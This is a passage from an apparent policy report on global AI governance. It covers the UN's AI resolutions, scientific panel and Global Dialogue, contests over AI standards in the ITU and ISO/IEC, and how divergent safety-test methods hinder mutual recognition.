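China takes over the chair in 2027 and will host the next summit, where it is likely to raise AI governance again. It will have more control over the agenda and the first drafts, but it will still need India's consent to a joint declaration. China could avoid that problem by making the open-source community voluntary, since BRICS already lets members take part in some industrial projects according to their national priorities. India might accept a project it did not have to join, and Brazil, Russia and South Africa could then work with Chinese models under the BRICS name, much as they could in WAICO.

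## The United Nations as the forum of states left out elsewhere

The BRICS leaders wanted AI governance with the United Nations at its core, and most developing countries take the same position. They already belong to the UN, so they don't need an invitation to take part. Each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, which gives the Maldives, a country of about half a million people, as much formal weight as the United States. The Group of 77, a negotiating group of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, makes up a majority of the members.

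At the UN these countries can also insist that development matters as much as safety. In a joint statement with China in July 2026, the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a UN consultation that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

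Indonesia's minister summed up her country's view as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister gave a practical reason for putting capacity first, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. He said Malawi lacks reliable electricity, affordable data and trained people, but others expect it to meet the same high standards as countries that have them.

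The drawback of the General Assembly is that its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. A majority can pass one but cannot oblige the United States or China to follow it.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote and each with well over a hundred co-sponsors. In March the United States led *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265). In July China led *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (resolution 78/311). Both exclude military AI.

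| Subject | 78/265, led by the United States | 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Safe and trustworthy AI that supports development | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity |
| Human rights | Asks states to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Asks for respect for human rights in general terms |
| Privacy | Part of the definition of trustworthy AI | Not mentioned |
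| Safeguards | Testing before release, incident reporting, labels on AI-generated content | Mainly action against bias and support for more languages |
| Role of the UN | Helping to reach global consensus on safe AI | Coordinating international development cooperation |

The G7's Hiroshima process and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", so the United States got the whole UN membership to approve language that a few rich countries had developed. To win that approval, American negotiators included a good deal on development, such as financing, training and technology transfer. The resolution has seven points on assistance to developing countries and 17 on how governments should promote AI, most of which concern rules and safeguards.

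China kept the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" but devoted almost all of its own resolution to capacity-building. It also adapted another American phrase. The US-led resolution mentions a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" in a passage on competition and on cooperation between governments and companies. China gave the same idea its own paragraph and addressed it to the "international community". China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) presented it as one of the resolution's main purposes. The new context meant that China could use the phrase against American export controls, which treat buyers differently depending on their country.

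The Chinese-led resolution also expresses concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development. China regards American technology restrictions as illegitimate, so it could cite this passage against them. The United States could reply that its export controls are lawful. Neither resolution mentions chips. Both support transferring technology only "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner must consent.

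Each sponsor steered the issue towards its own aims without forcing the other to vote against its resolution. On the governance of AI itself, the American-led resolution gave the UN a larger role than the other resolution did. Its last paragraph acknowledges that the UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe AI, a view that the next American administration did not share.

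### The Group of Friends

In UN diplomacy, a "group of friends" is an informal set of governments that promote a subject together. China followed up its resolution with a group of friends on AI capacity-building. It chairs the group with Zambia, which had also been an early sponsor of the American resolution.

The group held four open meetings and three workshops in China in about two years, according to *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*, a report in the state newspaper China Daily (Zhang, 2026). Nearly 200 representatives of member states took part. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said more workshops would follow in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, in cooperation with the UN's economic and social affairs department. Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo, told a meeting in May 2026 that capacity-building "is not a transfer, it is a partnership".

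Such workshops can help officials plan an AI strategy, but 200 participants is a small number for a group meant to serve most of the developing world. The group is probably more useful to China for keeping capacity-building on the UN's agenda and for meeting governments that might join other Chinese projects.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. Its main decisions on AI were to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, both of which the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had recommended that month. Members also asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to fund AI capacity-building.

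In January 2025, Costa Rica and Spain began leading negotiations on how the two bodies would work. One difficult question was who would choose the scientists. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that many Western governments wanted an independent panel chosen on merit, while many developing countries wanted states to have more control.

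A May 2025 draft would have had a committee of 20 choose the panel's members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Member states would have nominated and elected half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half. By June the negotiators had replaced the committee with a simpler procedure in which the Secretary-General proposes a list of 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them.

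The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gave the panel more independence than the June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). In June the negotiators only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but in August they required it, ruled out UN employees, and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Developing countries gained more from the changes to the dialogue's topics. The June draft listed "capacity gaps" without further detail. The final resolution adds access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing to that topic, and includes open-source models as a new one.

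A late June draft included a more ambitious plan for talks on a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, but CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the negotiators removed it in July. Instead, the chairs of the second dialogue are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and dialogue.

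The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United States did not ask for a vote on it, although at the same meeting it demanded a vote on an unrelated resolution and was the only country to oppose that one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### "Significant overreach"

The American position became much clearer four weeks later, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The next day the UN launched the dialogue in New York, and the United States stayed away.

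American officials were open to some international work on AI. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes a State Department spokesperson who said the United States would support approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That week, President Trump had told the General Assembly he hoped the UN could "play a constructive role" in a project to use AI to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

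In February 2026 the General Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of 40 panel members, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" advanced technologies.

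The UN approved the 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, but Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to a member nominated by Russia. The other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia. Apart from the United States, no government that had signed the Pax Silica Declaration by then voted against or abstained.

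The panel may only summarise existing research, in reports that must be "non-prescriptive", and the dialogue is a two-day meeting once a year, so the charge that the UN was trying to regulate AI does not fit their powers. A more reasonable worry is that they could lead to something stronger, since governments often discuss a subject at the UN for years before negotiating rules on it. According to CSIS, the Trump administration also thinks that such bodies tend to favour burdensome regulation and that China has growing influence over them.

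### The panel's first report

The panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Two are American, despite the US vote, and two are German. One of the two chairs must be from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

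The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. It found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries combined. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling the agents lag behind.

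These findings gave scientific support both to developing countries' complaints about concentration and to other participants' concerns about safety. But Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel can tell governments that control methods are inadequate, but it leaves them to decide whether to slow development, pay for research or do nothing.

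### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN advisory body had found that 118 states were in none of seven earlier AI initiatives, which leaves 75 that had joined at least one. Even if all 75 came to Geneva, at least 88 of the 118 also attended, assuming that all 163 countries were UN members. No earlier government meeting on AI had included so many of these excluded states.

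Many ministers from developing countries asked for money and equipment. Pakistan's minister called inclusion without investment "an empty promise" and, like Zimbabwe's, supported a proposed Global Fund for AI. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, also supported the fund in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). It wanted countries to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, and argued that developing countries should control how others use their national data and receive a fair share of the benefits.

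The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, rather than a minister. She did not repeat the attack on the UN's mandate. She argued that voluntary cooperation between governments and companies was the only approach to AI security that could adapt quickly enough, because companies know what their systems can do and governments do not. She also promoted the export of complete American AI systems to partner countries.

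China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to remain the main channel for AI governance. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), he said countries should be free to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. Five weeks later, Reuters revealed the American draft letter that would have made partners choose sides.

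The two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary, and the governments did not negotiate a declaration. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the summary identifies. The first is that AI has great promise for development but also carries risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit. The third is that governments and companies must respect human rights, and especially protect children. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few governments would dispute these points, but they leave open what anyone should do.

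UN officials also presented an expanded online directory of the UN's work on AI. It has more than 1,000 entries and now lists training courses and fellowships. The officials' analysis showed that this work is scattered, with only 87 initiatives involving more than one UN body. Training was much less common than tools and research.

### What the UN can and cannot deliver

The UN is good at giving governments a common body of evidence and a place to compare their rules. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) identifies "interoperability", or making different countries' rules work together, as the most promising area. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested achieving minimum interoperability by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reporting. A company in Kenya could then test its product once and use the results in several markets. Governments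 could agree on much of this without settling the rivalry between the United States and China.

The UN has difficulty paying for AI. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources", so any extra money has to come from voluntary contributions. The Global Fund for AI is still a proposal. The UN also has no chips of its own and no authority over export licences, so even a well-funded programme could supply advanced chips only with the consent of the governments that control their export.

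The panel and the dialogue cannot make binding rules either. Magliveras argues that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot lead to hard law and that no treaty is under discussion. In Geneva, however, Bahrain's minister mentioned early work through the Digital Cooperation Organization, a smaller group, towards a study of a possible global AI treaty.

The General Assembly could begin negotiations on an AI treaty if enough members wanted them, as it did on cybercrime. Many Western governments preferred an existing Council of Europe convention, but Russia wanted a UN treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on one, and it adopted the text five years later. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a majority could write rules for frontier AI without binding the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

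Military AI is outside the remit of both new bodies. UN members discuss it separately, in disarmament resolutions and talks. Secretary-General António Guterres still repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening of the Geneva meeting. Excluding military AI probably made consensus easier, but it leaves out uses that worry many of the same governments.

### Whether the UN can bridge the camps

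The voting record suggests that the UN can bring most members of both camps together. The United States and China each joined the consensus on the other's resolution in 2024, and in 2026 nearly all of the United States' partners disagreed with it over the panel. A network on AI capacity-building, initiated by Kenya and Saudi Arabia and launched in 2025, also includes members of both camps. Speaking for the network in Geneva, Senegal's minister named Brazil, China, Germany, India, Japan and Kazakhstan among the participants. Germany, India and Japan have joined Pax Silica, Brazil and China have signed the WAICO agreement, and Kazakhstan has done both.

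But this agreement did not require governments to give up a supplier, open a laboratory to inspectors or limit what their companies could build. The 2024 resolutions also passed under an American administration that saw more value in the UN than its successor. CSIS concludes that the later American rejection greatly reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance, because meaningful global governance is difficult without the leading AI power.

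Chatham House takes a narrower view of the UN's purpose. It accepts that the UN process can neither constrain the United States and China nor compete with Pax Silica and WAICO, but thinks it can reduce friction among other countries. This claim is more convincing, because if Brazil, India and Germany can recognise one another's safety tests, they will have less reason to adopt either power's whole system. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among experts who doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. One expert compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's.

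### Forum shopping at the UN

China supported the UN but also built an organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO nine days after negotiators in New York circulated a near-final draft on the panel and dialogue, so China did not wait to see how well the UN bodies worked. In a speech a year later, Ambassador Jia both defended the UN as the main channel and invited governments to the Shanghai conference. Ten days after the speech, 29 states signed the WAICO agreement.

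Now that WAICO has a founding agreement, China can increasingly forum-shop between it and the UN, though founding a new organisation is not itself forum shopping. At the UN, China can win broad support for principles such as equal access to AI, and the United States looks isolated when it objects. But China also has to negotiate there with Western governments over human rights, and it cannot choose the panel's members. China hosts WAICO and is its strongest technological power, and the United States has no seat. China therefore has good reason to take general principles to the UN, and training projects and technical cooperation to WAICO.

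One of WAICO's declared tasks is to support the UN's work. Magliveras thinks that if WAICO did produce binding rules, the UN could hardly exclude it from the Global Dialogue.

The United States also chooses its forums. In 2024 it used the General Assembly to spread its preferred principles. Under President Trump it has turned to Pax Silica and direct deals with partner governments, where it does not need the Group of 77's agreement. Less powerful states have fewer choices, but they too can ask for a voice at the United Nations and for technology from China or the United States.

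The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek the "common understandings" that resolution 79/325 calls for. Later meetings would alternate between Geneva and New York under the resolution, but the General Assembly can decide on the dialogue's future in the session that begins in September 2027. Chatham House notes that a new Secretary-General could not abolish the dialogue alone but could give it less priority. If it faded away, China would still have WAICO and the United States would still have Pax Silica, but many smaller states would lose one of the few AI forums in which they have a seat.

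## AI standards contests in the ITU and ISO

The UN General Assembly can only recommend principles for AI, but one UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), also writes technical standards, which set out a common way for different organisations to build, test or describe something. Two non-governmental organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write AI standards together. A state with little influence in the ITU can take its proposals to ISO and IEC, and vice versa.

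### Why voluntary standards matter

Most standards are voluntary, but a company that ignores them can lose customers because its products don't work with everyone else's. Some standards rely on patented technology, so every company that follows them has to pay the patent holder for a licence. Governments can make a standard compulsory in practice by asking for it when they buy equipment, or compulsory in law by referring to it in legislation.

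The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base product regulations on the relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. The World Bank lists national security, health, the environment and geography among the legitimate reasons for departing from a standard. In 2002 Peru used an international food standard to win a WTO case against a European rule on which fish could be sold as sardines.

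In a 2012 ruling on a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, WTO judges refused to treat a group's specification as an international standard because new members could join only by invitation. A standard written by Pax Silica, whose members the United States invites, would probably fail the same test. A WAICO standard might also face a challenge, because WAICO's Council must approve later members.

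The agreement covers goods, such as chips, robots and medical devices. An online chatbot is more likely to count as a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are weaker.

### How the ITU makes a standard

The ITU has 194 member states, and companies can also join its technical work. Every four years, its standardisation assembly sets the topics for its study groups (ITU, *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly*, 2024). A government or company then proposes a standard on one of those topics. If the study group accepts the proposal, it appoints editors, who revise the draft over several meetings.

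Most technical drafts go through a fast approval procedure. Once the study group agrees a draft is ready, members have four weeks to comment. If nobody objects, the draft becomes an ITU Recommendation.

Drafts with policy or regulatory implications go through the slower Traditional Approval Process. The ITU consults its member governments, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree that the study group may consider the draft for approval. The draft is then approved only if no government opposes it at the meeting. In July 2026, for example, a study group did not approve a draft after such a consultation, according to ITU (2026).

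A single determined government can block a politically sensitive standard at the ITU, so the organization is less useful for imposing standards on other states than its one-state, one-vote rule suggests.

### How ISO and IEC make one

Each country has one member in ISO, its national standards body. Some are private, like the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), while others are government agencies, as in China. Membership status affects how far a country can take part in technical committees. The consultancy Mesopartner counted 165 national bodies in ISO, of which 124 were full members.

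ISO and IEC handle information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1, which has a subcommittee for AI called SC 42. A proposal for a new standard needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five of them must promise to supply experts. The experts write a draft and revise it in response to comments. National bodies then vote on the draft, and abstentions aren't counted. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

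SC 42 had 49 participating members in 2025. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so if all 49 members, and nobody else, voted for or against, 13 votes against would block it. Neither the United States nor China could do that alone, whereas either could block a sensitive text in the ITU.

| | ITU | SC 42 of ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 194 states, plus companies and other organisations | National standards bodies, 49 participating and 26 observing in 2025 |
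| Approving a disputed draft | No government may oppose a policy-sensitive text | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Scope in AI | Mainly AI in telecommunications and related technology | AI in general |
| Most useful resource | Diplomats, and staff who can attend many study groups | Technical experts and an active national body |

### Which forum suits whom

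Developing countries already have seats in the ITU, and their telecoms ministries know it well. To take part in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI standards, a country needs a functioning standards body and specialists who can spend years on drafts. Developing countries make up about a third of SC 42's member countries, compared with roughly two-thirds of the UN's.

China has diplomatic support among developing countries and large telecoms companies that can send staff to ITU meetings. American and European companies have put more of their effort into other engineering bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's basic protocols, and 3GPP, which develops mobile network standards. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* makes this contrast and presents the ITU as a place where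 China can use its influence. But Chinese companies also take part in the IETF and are very active in 3GPP.

The United States is better placed in ISO and IEC than in the ITU, because ANSI runs the secretariats of both JTC 1 and SC 42. ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) that the ITU's government membership lets authoritarian states promote harmful standards there. The approval rules weaken this argument, since democratic governments can use their own membership to stop such standards if they notice the draft and send someone to oppose it.

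### The facial-recognition draft

In November 2017 an ITU study group began work on requirements for facial recognition in video surveillance. The draft attracted little outside attention until December 2019, when the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported on leaked documents. ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles.

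The companies wanted different manufacturers' surveillance systems to work together, according to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019). That is an ordinary purpose for a standard. Critics worried about the use of such systems against the Uyghurs in China and argued that parts of the proposals were policy rather than engineering.

In March 2020 the study group moved the draft to the Traditional Approval Process, which gave every government a chance to oppose it. That summer the experts debated what to do with it but reached no consensus, according to ITU (2020). In April 2021 the British government proposed deleting it in *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021), and the study group agreed that month to stop work (record of ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems*, 2017).

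Less controversial surveillance standards went ahead. In 2019 the ITU had published *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services*, which covers searching video and detecting events in it. At the meeting where members dropped the facial-recognition draft, the same experts completed three other texts on cameras and video surveillance (ITU, 2021). A related draft on recognising vehicles, which shared two editors with the abandoned one, was still on the work programme in 2024, under the faster approval procedure.

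The main fear was that developing countries would adopt the facial-recognition standard. Experts told the Financial Times that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often turn ITU standards into policy. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, an online human rights group, said African states tended to follow China and the ITU because they lacked the resources to write their own standards.

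No country could adopt this standard because the ITU never finished it, but Chinese companies still sold surveillance equipment to many developing countries. A city that buys a complete system from one supplier gets that supplier's specifications whether or not the ITU has approved them, so these sales probably did more than the ITU to spread Chinese technical choices.

Buying surveillance equipment does not determine how a government will use it. Jili and co-authors examined claims that China would use the COVID-19 pandemic to promote authoritarian uses of technology abroad. Their three cases, Brazil, South Africa and Vietnam, all used surveillance technology but responded to the pandemic differently, which suggests that domestic politics also mattered.

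### Huawei's "New IP"

Huawei made a more ambitious proposal in September 2019, asking the ITU to develop new network protocols by "extending and redesigning" the Internet Protocol, the rules for addressing data and sending it between networks. The state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom supported the plan. ETNO, which represents European telecoms operators, also lists China's industry ministry among those that presented it.

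Huawei argued that future services such as holograms and remote surgery would need networks with more flexible addresses and guaranteed delivery times. If the ITU had agreed, it would have taken over work that belonged to the IETF. This was an attempt at regime shifting, because Huawei wanted to move the design of the internet's core protocols from a body of engineers to one whose members are governments.

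Opponents had technical and commercial objections. The Internet Society, a non-profit with a stake in the outcome through its close ties to the IETF, warned that the new addresses would not be compatible with existing ones and could split the internet into separate networks. It also pointed out that one capability under discussion, worldwide delivery within a millisecond, is physically impossible because light travels only about 300 kilometres in that time. European operators did not want to replace equipment before they had recovered its cost.

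In mid-2020 Huawei renamed the plan "Future Vertical Communication Networks" without changing its substance. That December, two ITU study groups refused to take it on and agreed to stop discussing it until at least the next assembly, in March 2022. Parts of it came back in 2021 under other names, including "polymorphic networking", and related proposals went to the IETF.

Huawei needed broad agreement in the ITU for its new protocols and did not get it. Even with that agreement, European operators would have had little reason to install them. A state or company can take a standard to a friendlier forum, but it still needs others to build and buy products that use the standard.

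*Corporations and the making of public standards in international law* argues that Western opposition to Chinese proposals in the ITU was officially about privacy and human rights but also involved other issues, such as corporate influence over public standard-setting. The New IP proposal fits this account well, because much of the opposition to it came from companies and engineers defending existing networks and institutions.

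### SC 42 and ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42 has had much less conflict. JTC 1 created it in 2017 at a meeting in Vladivostok, Russia, and appointed an American, Wael Diab, as chair. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. In December 2020 it had 31 participating members and six published standards. By 2025 it had published 40 and had more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

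ISO's best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation has to set an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess risks and effects on people, choose safeguards, check whether they work and correct problems. An outside auditor can then certify that it has done so.

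SC 42 has since added guidance on assessing an AI system's impact (ISO/IEC 42005) and requirements for auditors (ISO/IEC 42006). The second matters for trade because a foreign customer has little reason to trust a certificate if competence standards for auditors differ between countries.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's procedures and does not show that a particular model is safe. The standard sets no limit on a model's abilities and no maximum failure rate, so two certified companies could assess the same danger and reach opposite decisions about releasing a model.

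This generality probably explains why rivals could agree. Nobody had to disclose a model, give up a technology or accept another government's view of acceptable speech. Companies everywhere also benefit from one certificate that foreign customers recognise. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in 2024 instead of writing a competing one.

Cooperation continued as relations between the governments worsened. According to *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the resolutions from SC 42's October 2024 meeting passed unanimously unless marked otherwise. In May 2026 the United States, China and Russia were all listed as participating members for JTC 1's meeting in São Paulo (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

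### Measuring influence

Americans held four of the 19 posts listed in SC 42's 2025 business plan, while a Chinese expert held one. The list includes posts leading groups that SC 42 shares with other committees. Irish nationals also held four posts (one expert held two), Japanese experts three and British experts two. The Chinese expert was convenor of the working group on computational approaches. A convenor manages the discussion and can influence its pace, but still needs agreement from the other countries' experts.

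Houlin Zhao of China held the ITU's top post, secretary-general, from 2015 to 2022. His successor, the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won a second term unopposed in November 2026, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

Other ITU posts have been more contested. At the 2024 standardisation assembly in New Delhi, Russia blocked European and North American nominees for study-group posts, and members held a rare vote. The European and North American candidates all won, averaging 82 votes out of 92, while the Russian candidates all lost, averaging 42 out of 94, according to *WTSA-24*, an account by DNSRF, a non-profit that studies internet governance.

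The case for Chinese dominance relies more on how active China is. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, says in *Countering China's Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* that China sends the largest delegations to study groups and has flooded them with proposals. Congress was concerned enough to order a study of Chinese influence on standards, which became CIRA's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022).

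A high proposal count can show that a country has many engineers at the meetings, but it doesn't measure influence. A proposal can fail, as New IP did, or succeed on a subject that few people care about. The study group that abandoned the facial-recognition draft in April 2021 sent 24 other texts for approval that month, including a framework for systems that test people's sense of smell. At the same meeting, members began work on metadata for judging how attractive phone photographs are.

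Comparing the organisations by output would be just as misleading. The ITU has more than 470 AI standards and related publications finished or in development, while SC 42 had published 40 standards by 2025. But many of the ITU's texts cover narrow uses of AI in networks or multimedia, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that works with AI. A better measure would be how many companies, buyers and regulators use a standard, and whether its content would have been different without a particular country's involvement.

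### Dividing the work in 2026

The 2024 assembly also settled some of the competition between the ITU and other standards bodies. Members adopted a resolution on AI that focuses on its use in telecommunications and related technology. Negotiators kept out proposals to have the ITU work on AI safety and trustworthiness, subjects that SC 42 already covers. Delegates from South Africa and Brazil did much to help members agree on the AI text. Global Partners Digital (2024) found that none of the resolutions it had worried about expanded the ITU's mandate.

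The boundary between network security and AI safety is not very clear in practice. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) describes work on security threats to AI agents, on agents' digital identities and on frameworks for trusting them. This work can count as network security, but it is close to AI safety.

The ITU, ISO and IEC have tried to limit duplication. They run a shared database with the engineering association IEEE that lists more than 800 AI standards and publications. The ITU and SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, have formal access to each other's work. The three organisations have also published papers on detecting deepfakes, and they adopted a joint statement at their second AI standards summit, held in Seoul in December 2025.

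Governments at the ITU's plenipotentiary conference, its highest decision-making meeting, agreed in Doha in November 2026 to support international AI standards and to help developing countries build skills (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 member states attended and 158 signed the final texts.

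Before the conference, some governments proposed giving the ITU a larger role in running the internet, and others wanted to end talks on revising an old telecoms treaty. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how governments settled these disputes, and the ITU restricted access to the provisional texts.

The United States has been less hostile to the standards bodies than to the UN's AI panel. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. ITU members had dropped the best-known draft standard of this kind four years earlier. The United States stayed in the ITU and sponsored Bogdan-Martin's re-election. American companies would lose influence if their government stopped taking part in the meetings.

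The European Union coordinates its members' positions, and in June 2026 its ministers approved a common one for the Doha conference, set out in the Council of the EU's *ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026). But the EU also has its own standards organisations, which are writing standards to support its AI Act. A company that follows the officially recognised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law.

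European experts decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for the AI Act. The standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives as well as to other people, while the Act addresses the risks products pose to health, safety or fundamental rights. The experts therefore began a separate European standard on quality management. SC 42 has listed coordination with the European bodies as a challenge, although the two sides still work together on many projects.

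### What WAICO could add

WAICO's mandate to align its members' technical standards could make it a competitor to the ITU and ISO or a lobby within them. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's members will keep a real choice of standards or end up adopting Chinese-led ones.

As a lobby, WAICO would be better at winning elections than at getting disputed standards approved. If the 37 members that SESEC lists all voted together, they would have about a fifth of the votes in the ITU. That could decide a close election for a post, but it could not get a policy-sensitive standard approved if even one government objected. They would be weaker in ISO and IEC. Of the 25 participating members listed for JTC 1's São Paulo meeting, only Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement that summer.

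WAICO could have more effect inside its member countries, where China could train officials to use Chinese national standards and offer equipment that follows them. WAICO could also pay for experts from poorer members to attend SC 42, which would strengthen the existing system and build goodwill toward China among those experts.

### Where the split lies

Formal AI standards have not split into American and Chinese sets. The two countries sit on the same committee, and China has adopted its main management standard. The clearest departure from that standard so far is European, and it came from a difference in law rather than an attempt to build a rival bloc.

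Chips and the software that runs on them are more divided. Programs written for Nvidia's chips often need substantial changes to run on Huawei's because each company has its own programming tools. No international committee chose this incompatibility, but American export controls made it more important by giving Chinese developers a reason to move away from Nvidia's chips and tools.

Since September 2025, China has required labels on AI-generated content, with a compulsory national standard for how to apply them. Many Western companies record where an image came from using a different system, developed by an industry coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft. A company can attach both kinds of label to one image, so the difference adds cost but doesn't close either market.

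Standards for connecting models to other software are less divided so far. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which lets AI models use outside tools and data, and Chinese companies including Alibaba and Baidu adopted it without any vote by governments. Security rules for AI agents could still diverge, particularly if governments disagree about who may issue an agent's digital identity.

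### If safety tests diverge

Incompatible safety tests would cause more serious problems than incompatible labels because they would hinder mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's test result or licence instead of repeating the work. To do that safely, both governments need to test for the same danger, use comparable methods and trust each other's laboratories.

Small differences in test method can change the result. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 0.5% of attempts to misuse it, and each attempt is independent. One country's standard requires 100 attempts and another's requires 1,000, and a model passes either standard only if it never gives dangerous help. The chance of passing is 0.995^100, or about 61%, in the first country and 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, in the second. The two governments could reach opposite verdicts on the same model even if both countries'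 laboratories tested it honestly.

The second government could not accept the first's result without lowering its own standard, so it would have to retest the model, at extra cost, or refuse it. The first government could accept the second's passes without reducing safety, but it would learn little from a failure, because a model that fails the longer test might well pass the shorter one. Recognition would work in only one direction, which governments may find politically difficult to accept.

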